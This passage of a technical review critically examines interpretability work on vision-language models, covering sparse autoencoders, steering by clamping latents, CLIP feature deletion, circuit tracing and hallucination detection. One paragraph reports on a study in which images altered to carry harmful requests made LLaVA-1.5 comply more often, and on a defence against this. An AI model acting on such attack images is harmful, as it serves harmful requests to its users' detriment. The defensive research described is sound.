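$$\omega_k=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\cos(t_i,\,v_i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the text token with the $i$-th highest activation and $v_i$ is the matching image token. An example's score is the sum of $\omega_k$ over the latents it activates. The researchers kept the highest-scoring examples from a set of 40,000 and trained LLaVA-NeXT on them to prefer the better of two answers.

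On a benchmark of open-ended questions about images, the model trained on the best 20% of the data scored 104.20, which the paper gives as 108% of the score with all the data. A simpler filter counts the latents active on both an image token and a text token. The model trained on the half of the data selected this way scored 108.17, given as 115% of the score with all the data. These percentages can't both be right if they share a baseline, because the first implies a full-data score of about 96 and the second about 94. Each result is also the best from several data proportions, which tends to exaggerate the gain.

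It is also unclear how much the match between modalities contributes. Adding up weights favours examples that activate many latents, and a filter that only counts active latents also beat random selection in most cases. The cosine filter may therefore work partly because it picks pictures and texts with a lot of content. Lou and colleagues repeated the experiment with Chameleon, on both the original dataset and a second one, and the filter again usually beat random selection. No other team in this group of studies has tried it. An existing method that requires training an extra model performed about as well, with a slightly higher peak.

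### Reading image tokens with a text dictionary

Training and labelling a large collection of dictionaries takes a lot of resources. According to *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Gemma Scope, Google's collection for Gemma 2, took about 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3. Applying such dictionaries directly to images would take far fewer resources, and it might work, since some latents trained on text in Claude 3 Sonnet also responded to photographs.

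In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) built a model for this purpose by connecting CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model, and training only a linear projector between them. Because they didn't change the language model, its text dictionaries still fitted it. The resulting model works, though less well than LLaVA-1.5, scoring 39.6% on one question-answering benchmark where LLaVA-1.5 scored 62.0%.

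An older technique, the logit lens, converts activations into words by applying the model's output matrix. It is informative only in later layers, where activations begin to resemble predictions of the next word. Gemma Scope has a dictionary for every layer, so Venhoff and colleagues could follow the image tokens from the first layer onward.

At each layer, they measured the reconstruction error, averaged over the image tokens, and the fraction of latents that were active. They then removed latents that were active on a large share of inputs, took the three most active remaining latents for each image, and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the picture. For comparison, they gave the language model the same information as text.

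All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the text dictionary reconstructed image tokens poorly, used too many latents and rarely gave a fitting description. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that the model gradually converts the image into its existing language features.

Vector length could explain part of this result. The error isn't divided by the size of the activations, so image vectors three times as long as text vectors would have nine times the error at the same relative accuracy. Longer vectors also push more latents over their thresholds. Both measures could improve just because the image vectors approach the usual length for text. The descriptions are harder to explain by vector length, and they are the strongest of the three pieces of evidence.

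In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, a second team repeated the test and found the late convergence again with Gemma, but not with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each language model has its own dictionaries, so it isn't clear whether Llama processes images differently or its dictionaries are less suited to images.

More evidence supports the mismatch before convergence. Lou and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on images and text reconstructed activations better than text-trained ones in every multimodal model they tested. On Chameleon, the text-trained dictionary gave worse results than setting the activations to zero. It averaged 24,758 active latents per token, about 19% of the dictionary, compared with 50 for the multimodal dictionary. On Anole, a variant of Chameleon that can generate images, the text-trained dictionary also did worse than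 setting the activations to zero, although it had only 62 active latents. A normal level of sparsity therefore doesn't guarantee that a dictionary fits the images.

### What a text dictionary can't report

A dictionary trained only on text has no direction for features that never occur in text. It can still label content with such features, because a latent activates on any input with a large enough component along its encoder direction.

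Suppose that an image token represents a wire mesh with strength 5, along a direction that text never uses. If this direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the "knitting" latent, the latent's activation is $5\times0.2=1$, the same as for a sentence that mentions knitting with strength 1. A researcher who looks only at the three most active latents would think the token represents knitting. Checking the error for each token would reveal the mistake, because the reconstruction misses 96% of this token's squared length.

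This confound also affects claims about convergence. The error on image tokens, relative to the length of their vectors, would have to be close to the usual error for text to show that the tokens contain little besides language features.

One solution is to continue training a text-trained SAE's dictionary on activations from the corresponding multimodal model. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) did this using 50,000 pairs of images and questions. Training on only the text tokens changed the dictionary least and left the lowest share of variance unexplained. Training on image tokens, or on all tokens, rotated the directions much more in early layers, which agrees with the early mismatch that Venhoff and colleagues found. But once a direction has rotated, its old description may no longer apply, and writing new descriptions for the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries alone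 would take about half a million requests to a language model.

The opposite solution is to change the image tokens so that they fit the dictionary. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, the researchers kept the image encoder and language model fixed and added the text SAE's reconstruction error to the projector's training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{text}}+\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\big\lVert h^{(l)}-\hat h^{(l)}\big\rVert^2$$

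where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the answer, $M$ is a set of layers and $h^{(l)}$ is an image token's activation vector at layer $l$. Image tokens then fitted the text dictionary immediately, in Llama as well as Gemma, and on average the descriptions matched the picture more than three times as often. The effect on performance was mixed. The smallest Gemma model usually lost some accuracy, while the Llama model improved on most benchmarks.

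This makes a new model easier to interpret, but it reveals little about models trained without the extra loss. The loss also rewards the projector for discarding any visual information that the text dictionary can't express and the model doesn't need to predict the answer. The language model could then lose access to that information.

A latent may match an object in the image but activate most strongly outside that object. The same researchers checked whether the image token that most activates an object's latent lies inside the box around that object. With Gemma-2-2b, it did so 93% of the time for DINOv2, 70% for I-JEPA and only 20% for CLIP. CLIP did better with a larger language model but remained behind DINOv2. LLaVA uses CLIP, so a "cat" latent that activates on a background patch may describe a cat elsewhere in the picture.

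### Image tokens that resemble text may no longer matter

Rajaram and colleagues tested at which layers the model still needs its image tokens. They set all of these tokens to zero at a given layer and checked the resulting description. This ruined the description in the early layers but had almost no effect after layer 12 of 32. The researchers concluded that the text tokens already contain the image's content by then.

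However, they measured the coherence of the text, and a description of the wrong picture could also be coherent. In a second experiment, which supports their conclusion, they added the direction for a different object class to the image tokens, and the model described that object. The effect weakened in later layers, as expected if the model no longer uses those tokens there. Directions derived from words instead of images worked no better than random ones.

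Image tokens in Gemma look most like text from about layer 18 of 26, over two thirds of the way through, whereas LLaVA-NeXT seems to stop using its image tokens well before the halfway point. If other models also stop this early, the convergence with text may happen only after the model has stopped using the tokens. Researchers could test this by zeroing the image tokens in Gemma layer by layer and counting how many answers remain correct.

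Tests of reconstruction have the same problem. When Rajaram and colleagues replaced the image tokens' activations with SAE reconstructions, accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks fell only slightly. In the later layers, even a poor reconstruction might have had little effect on accuracy. When they replaced the activations of all tokens, accuracy dropped almost to chance. They attribute this drop to the training data, which was mostly captions and simple instructions, while the benchmarks used more complex multiple-choice questions.

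The choice of tokens may therefore matter as much as the choice of layer. An SAE for early image tokens can show what the language model receives, while one for later text tokens can show what information the model has extracted from the image. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* uses text tokens for the second purpose. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) places its SAE at layer 21 of 36 in the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time. If Qwen3-VL resembles LLaVA-NeXT, by that layer the image affects the answer mostly through text tokens.

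## Testing features by intervention and circuit tracing

A latent can have one clear meaning in both images and text and still have no effect on what the model writes. Suppose an activation vector has three entries and later layers use only the first two. An SAE is trained to reconstruct all three, so it may learn a latent along the third. That latent could be active only on koalas, but removing it would not change the model's answers. To find out whether the model uses a latent, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

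### Deleting, clamping and adding

Let $h$ be an activation vector in which latent $k$ has the value $z_k$ and the direction $d_k$. Researchers use three kinds of edit:

$$\text{deletion: } h-z_kd_k\qquad \text{clamping: } h+(\alpha-z_k)\,d_k\qquad \text{addition: } h+c\,d_k$$

Deletion removes the latent's contribution to test whether the model needs it. Clamping sets the latent to a chosen value $\alpha$ on every input, and addition shifts it by a fixed amount $c$. Both test whether the feature is enough to make a concept appear in the output. If deletion has no effect, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. A positive result from clamping is also ambiguous if $\alpha$ is so large that no real input would produce such activations.

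Any large change to an activation vector is likely to affect the output, so researchers need to compare an edit to a feature with an edit of the same size along a random latent's direction. When the edit deletes a latent, the random latents should be active on the same inputs, because most latents are zero on any given input and deleting a zero changes nothing.

Some researchers edit the code and pass the decoder's output to the next layer. This replaces $h$ with its reconstruction, so the model also loses whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. PatchSAE's reconstructions alone lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by more than three points. Running the model with the unedited reconstruction shows how much of an effect comes from this loss. Adding the reconstruction error back to the decoder's output avoids the loss.

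The remaining control is to compare the intervention with a simple method that has the same aim, such as a prompt or a steering vector computed as the difference between two average activations. Such methods have often steered language models better than SAE latents have.

### Steering LLaVA with one latent

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* tested clamping on LLaVA-1.5. The researchers trained a Matryoshka SAE with 64 latents per neuron on patch vectors from layer 22 of CLIP's image encoder. They placed it between the encoder and LLaVA's projector, set one latent to the same value on every image token, and decoded the result. They did not change the language model or the question text.

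They gave LLaVA a plain white image and asked for a short love poem. Without steering, the poem was about love and mentioned the colour white. As they increased the value of a latent for pencils, the poem took on attributes of pencils and finally described only pencils. They also used negative values to suppress concepts. With a latent for knives, LLaVA first mistook the knives in a photograph for wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, while it still described the strawberries and the cutting board. A negative value does more than remove a latent, because it adds the opposite of the latent's direction. The SAE itself never produces negative values.

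To measure the effect, the researchers asked LLaVA to name what the image shows in exactly one word. They set each of 1,000 latents to 100 in turn and used CLIP to compare the answer with the 16 images that most activate the latent. With the white image, the average similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For scale, correct pairs of ImageNet pictures and class names averaged 0.283, and random pairs 0.185. The paper calls the gain about 22% "when considering the range" between these bounds, but 22% is the increase relative to the unsteered score. As a share of the range, the gain is

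$$\frac{0.259-0.212}{0.283-0.185}=48\%$$

A second test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ten latents. The similarity rose from 0.211 to 0.263, or 53% of the range, so steering also works when the image already shows something else.

The researchers used the first latents in the dictionary rather than selecting the best ones, which makes the average more credible. But in a Matryoshka SAE of this size, the first 1,000 latents all belong to the smallest nested group, so the result may not hold for the more specialised latents added later. The average also doesn't show how many latents worked. When Zhang and colleagues raised 100 object latents on a white picture, only 11 changed LLaVA-NeXT's output. However, they edited layer 25 of the language model, where the image tokens may no longer matter, while an edit in the image encoder changes the language model's input.

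These steering experiments include no random latents, no unedited reconstruction and no simple baseline. Comparing each steered answer with the top images of a different latent would need no new runs and would show how much of the 0.259 is specific to the chosen latent. A simple baseline could be to add the average difference between patch vectors of images with and without pencils. It would also help to test more natural values, because a value of 100 on all 576 tokens describes an image filled with pencils, which few photographs are.

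### Deleting latents in CLIP's image encoder

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, studied CLIP alone and included more controls. They first measured how precisely a latent steers CLIP's choice among 5,000 words. For an image $i$, let $P_i(v)$ be the probability of word $v$ before the edit and $\tilde P_i(v)$ the probability after it. The steerability of a latent is

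$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_v\big(\tilde P_i(v)-P_i(v)\big)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of images. If the edit moves all the probability onto one new word, $S$ is about 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten new words, $S$ is about 0.1. In layer 11, 1,322 of 12,000 latents scored above 0.1 when the researchers clamped them at 150. The score ignores what the words mean, so a latent that promotes both "carrot" and "organization" can still count as steerable.

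They also clamped a quarter of the layer's latents and a quarter of its neurons. The latents gave access to about 550 of the words and the neurons to about 50. The dictionary's large overall advantage comes from its size, since a quarter of it is about 12,000 latents, while a quarter of the layer is 192 neurons. On average, each neuron gave access to more words than each latent did.

The researchers then used deletion to remove a misleading cue. CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities, and the task was to classify gender without relying on blond hair. At each layer, they selected the latents whose average activation on blond people exceeded that on other people by some threshold, chose the threshold on validation data, and deleted these latents on the test data. The strict version required both overall accuracy and the accuracy of the worst-classified group to do well. The relaxed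 version allowed other groups to lose up to four points. The table gives the worst group's accuracy at the best layer:

| Deleted units | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Selected latents | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Random latents | 77.8% | 78.9% |
| Selected neurons | 78.9% | 80.6% |

Overall accuracy also rose slightly, so the gain didn't come at the expense of the other groups taken together. Deleting random latents barely changed accuracy, which also rules out the SAE's reconstruction as the source of the improvement. However, these deletions are a weak control for the choice of latents, because many of the random latents were probably inactive.

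The gain is also smaller than it looks. The worst group's accuracy changes in steps of 0.56 points, which suggests that the group has 180 photographs. If so, the model classified six more photographs correctly after the strict deletion and sixteen more after the relaxed one. The best result for latents was also chosen from 58 combinations of layer and SAE, compared with only 12 layers for neurons, so there were more chances of a high result. Still, none of the strict deletions of selected latents lowered the worst group's accuracy.

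The method helped less on Waterbirds, a set of artificial pictures in which the background misleads the classifier about the kind of bird. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 22.4% to 24.6% with strict deletion and to 36.6% with relaxed deletion, both below the 50% expected from guessing between the two classes.

Joseph and colleagues also tried to stop CLIP from obeying words written on a picture, as it did with the meerkat labelled "iPod". They compared latents on clean pictures with latents on the same pictures with added text, and included other latents with similar directions. This gave 495 of 49,152 latents to delete. They compared the result with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that adds a learned token to the class names and leaves the image encoder alone. The table shows accuracy on three sets of pictures with misleading text:

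| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Deleted latents | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Deleting latents alone beats the older method only on PAINT, by one point, so the paper's claim of state-of-the-art performance depends on combining the two. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.7 points, but ImageNet pictures rarely require reading, so this figure would barely change if the model lost the ability to read shop signs or labels. A set of questions about legitimate text would test for that loss.

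### Editing by modality

Yan and colleagues sorted features into groups with the Modality Dominance Score, then edited whole groups at once. When they validated the score with a deletion test, deleting image-dominant or text-dominant features had almost the same effect as deleting random ones. They report larger effects in their applications.

In one application, researchers tested whether CLIP represents gender differently in images and text. They encoded photographs and captions of men and women with the SAE, then classified each code as male or female according to which reference example it was closer to. Removing image-dominant latents from the image codes reduced accuracy by 17.65% for women and 5.64% for men. Removing text-dominant latents from the text codes reduced it by 7.27% for women and 28.67% for men. The researchers concluded that image-dominant features mainly preserve feminine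 concepts and that masculine concepts depend more on text.

A simpler explanation is that the classifier has only two possible answers. A deletion that happens to move all codes toward the male reference will therefore lower accuracy for women much more than for men, even if the deleted latents have nothing to do with gender. Deleting random latents would show how often this happens. The appendix describes such a baseline, but the paper gives no results for it.

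In another application, the researchers edited the embedding that Stable Diffusion v2, an image generator, uses to draw a picture. They gave it the prompt "Please draw an animal" and replaced part of the prompt's embedding with values from a picture of a horse. Replacing text-dominant coordinates produced a clear horse without the original background. Replacing image-dominant coordinates carried over background textures and, at high strength, distorted the picture. (The printed formula gives the horse less weight as the stated strength increases, so either the formula or the description must be the wrong way round.)

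These are coordinates of CLIP's own embedding, so the experiment tests groups of neurons, not SAE latents. The evidence consists of examples, and the groups may differ in size. In the deletion test on the same kind of encoder, 554 of 1,024 coordinates were text-dominant. If the same coordinates were text-dominant here, the edit copied more than half of the horse's embedding, and almost any edit that large might produce a horse. Copying an equally large random group of coordinates would show whether the size of the edit explains the result.

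The application to harmful inputs does include a control with random coordinates. The researchers altered images to carry harmful requests, which made LLaVA-1.5 more likely to comply. The defence adjusts such an image until a chosen group of its CLIP coordinates matches those of a harmless image. Without a defence, 73.3% of the attacks succeeded. Matching text-dominant coordinates reduced this to 24.9%, cross-modal ones to 35.4% and image-dominant ones to 62.7%. Matching an equal number of random coordinates reduced it to 54.3%.

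This is the strongest evidence that the groups differ in a way that affects another model. The same requests succeeded 10.0% of the time with an unaltered image, so the text-dominant defence removed about 76% of the added risk and the random one about 30%. However, there is no comparison with matching all the coordinates, which might work even better. If it did, there would be no reason to sort them. There is also no comparison of how well LLaVA answers ordinary questions about the adjusted image, which the success rate doesn't measure.

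### From single edits to attribution graphs

Steering shows that a feature affects the output, but not which other features lie between the two. An SAE can't easily supply these steps because it describes what a layer holds without describing how the layer computed it. In a transformer, each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. A transcoder imitates the MLP, predicting its output from its input $x$ with a few active latents:

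$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x)\approx W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each latent therefore has encoder weights, which determine what activates it, and a decoder direction, which is what it adds to the residual stream. Researchers can use these to trace how one latent contributes to another on a particular input:

1. They train a transcoder for every layer and put it in place of the MLP. They record the remaining error separately, so that the graph shows how much the transcoders fail to explain.
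2. They run the model on one prompt and hold its attention patterns, normalisation factors and active latents fixed. Everything that remains is linear.
3. They compute the effect of each active latent on each later latent, and on the words the model might produce.
4. They discard weak connections and group latents with similar roles.

The edge from a source latent $s$ to a target latent $t$ has the strength

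$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\;d_s^{\top}J_{s\to t}\,e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is its decoder direction and $e_t$ contains the target's encoder weights. The matrix $J_{s\to t}$ describes how the fixed attention and normalisation steps carry a vector from the source's token and layer to the target's. Draye and colleagues omit $a_s$, so their formula measures the effect per unit of activation.

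For example, suppose a "planet" latent on an image token has the value 2 and the direction $(1,0)$. A "red" latent on the same token has the value 1 and the direction $(0,1)$. Attention passes half of the token's vector to the last text token, where a "Mars" latent has the encoder weights $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. The edges are then

$$2\times0.5\times0.6=0.6\quad\text{and}\quad 1\times0.5\times0.8=0.4$$

If nothing else contributes, the "Mars" latent's reading is 1.0, and 60% of it comes from "planet".

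The graph takes the attention pattern as given, so it doesn't explain why the text token attended to that part of the image. This is a large part of what we want to know about a vision-language model, because only attention can move image content to the text tokens. The edges also apply only to one prompt. A large edit could change the attention pattern or activate other latents, so researchers need to test the graph's predictions on the running model.

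### Tracing Mars, sea otters and a sixth finger

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, applied this method to Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model that turns each image into 256 tokens. They trained transcoders with 48 active latents per token for all 34 layers of its language model, using text, captioned images and questions about images.

For a picture of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet", the graph led from general planet features to a feature that combined the appearance of Mars with its name. The planet features also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, which were not in the picture. For a sea otter, the researchers found a feature for sea lions, which look similar, and another for animals with "sea" in their names. Across their examples, features that combined appearance and meaning mostly appeared from about layer 20 onward.

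They also traced a mistake in which the model, given a hand with six fingers, answered that there were five. The graph contained a direct path from visual hand features to features for the number five, and they found no feature for six. They suggest that the image encoder may not represent the extra finger strongly enough, or that the model may ignore it. Their evidence for this case is the graph itself, and suppressing the hand features to see whether the answer changes would test the path.

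The researchers show one intervention in detail, using a picture of Mars. They traced the same prompt with a picture of Earth, then ran the Mars picture again while suppressing its middle-layer visual features for Mars and activating those from the Earth graph. Later features and the final output changed to Earth. This supports the claim that the selected features carry the planet's identity. But the researchers ran the experiment on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, and they judged the results by inspection. Applying the edit to the original model, with random features as a control, would be a stronger test.

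Human judgment entered at several stages. Automatic pruning usually left fewer than 2,000 features in a graph. Experts then looked at examples and attention maps for these features, decided what they meant and grouped them into a readable circuit. To make the meanings clearer, the researchers added 20 to 100 pictures related to the image they were tracing, including 30 of sea otters for the otter graph. These pictures could mislead the experts, because a feature for wet fur may seem to mean "sea otter" if the set contains many sea otters and few other wet animals. Having a second group of experts label the same features with a different set of pictures would show how much of the circuit depends on these choices. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the manual work makes quantitative evaluation difficult.

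### Visual grounding and hallucination

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, studied the same Gemma model and compared transcoders with SAEs. Both kinds of dictionary had 40,960 latents per layer and left about 5% of the variance unexplained. For a word in a caption, the researchers scored each image patch by adding up the contributions of its latents:

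$$S=\sum_{l,i}z_i^{(l)}\;d_i^{(l)}\cdot g^{(l)}$$

Here $z_i^{(l)}$ and $d_i^{(l)}$ are the value and direction of latent $i$ at layer $l$, and $g^{(l)}$ is the gradient, which measures how the word's score would respond to a small change in the MLP's output. They then removed the 1, 5 or 10 highest-scoring patches. In their examples, removing the transcoder's patches lowered the word's probability more than removing the SAE's.

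This intervention tests the choice of patches, not the individual features, and the paper shows examples instead of an average over many captions. In the formula, $\sum_i z_i d_i$ at each layer is the reconstructed MLP output without its bias. If the researchers summed the scores as written, the way a dictionary divides that output into features does not affect the map. The SAE and the transcoder reconstruct the same output about equally well, so their maps could then differ only because of their biases and reconstruction errors. Multiplying the real MLP output by the gradient would give a similar map without any dictionary, so the comparison needs that map as a baseline.

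As a control, the researchers paired images with questions such as "What is the capital of France?" Removing the highest-scoring patches then had practically no effect, which confirms that the model didn't need the image. The result is weaker evidence about the transcoder, because removing any other patches would presumably have had no effect either.

They also compared the graphs of hallucinated and correct answers, using 150 answers from a visual hallucination test. GPT-5 had labelled 100 of these as hallucinated and 50 as correct. For each graph, they measured five properties, including path length and the distance between connected tokens. The average token distance was 64.5 for hallucinated answers and 69.6 for correct ones, and the hallucinated answers relied slightly more on their strongest feature.

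A classifier that used all five properties reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning it scored a randomly chosen hallucinated answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one 68% of the time. Guessing should give an AUC of 0.50, but the paper's random classifier reached 0.55, which gives an idea of the noise in such a small sample. The difference in token distance might also reflect the length of the questions or answers. Damianos and colleagues describe the signal as modest and don't claim that it competes with detectors that use the model's output. They didn't test whether changing the graphs would stop the hallucinations, so the result is a correlation.

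Only 4 of the 40,960 latents were active for a single token, and just over half were active for between 21 and 100 different tokens. The researchers concluded that the features aren't monosemantic. Requiring a latent to be active for only one token is too strict a test, since a latent for dogs should be active for "dog", "dogs", "puppy" and perhaps "leash". But 45 latents were active for all 2,413 tokens the researchers examined, and it is hard to see what single concept those could represent.

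### What an edit can show about causes

The experiments on CelebA and harmful images give the clearest causal results, because the researchers measured the effect and compared it with the effect of random features. The LLaVA steering experiment shows that changing a direction in the image encoder can determine what the language model writes, but it doesn't show that an SAE was the best way to find that direction. The Mars experiment supports only one path in one graph.

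None of these results shows that the edited feature is monosemantic. If a latent responds to both knives and forks, suppressing it will still remove knives from a description, and a researcher who checks only for knives will consider the edit a success. A test of side effects has to include things the edit should not change, preferably ones that resemble the target or often appear with it.

The edits also don't test whether images and text share a feature, because the LLaVA and CLIP experiments changed only the image side. A direct test would be to clamp a latent that responds to dogs in both modalities, on the image tokens of one prompt and the text tokens of another, and check whether both edits make the model answer as if a dog were present. Rajaram and colleagues came close to this test when they added word-derived directions to LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens, but those directions worked no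 better than random ones.
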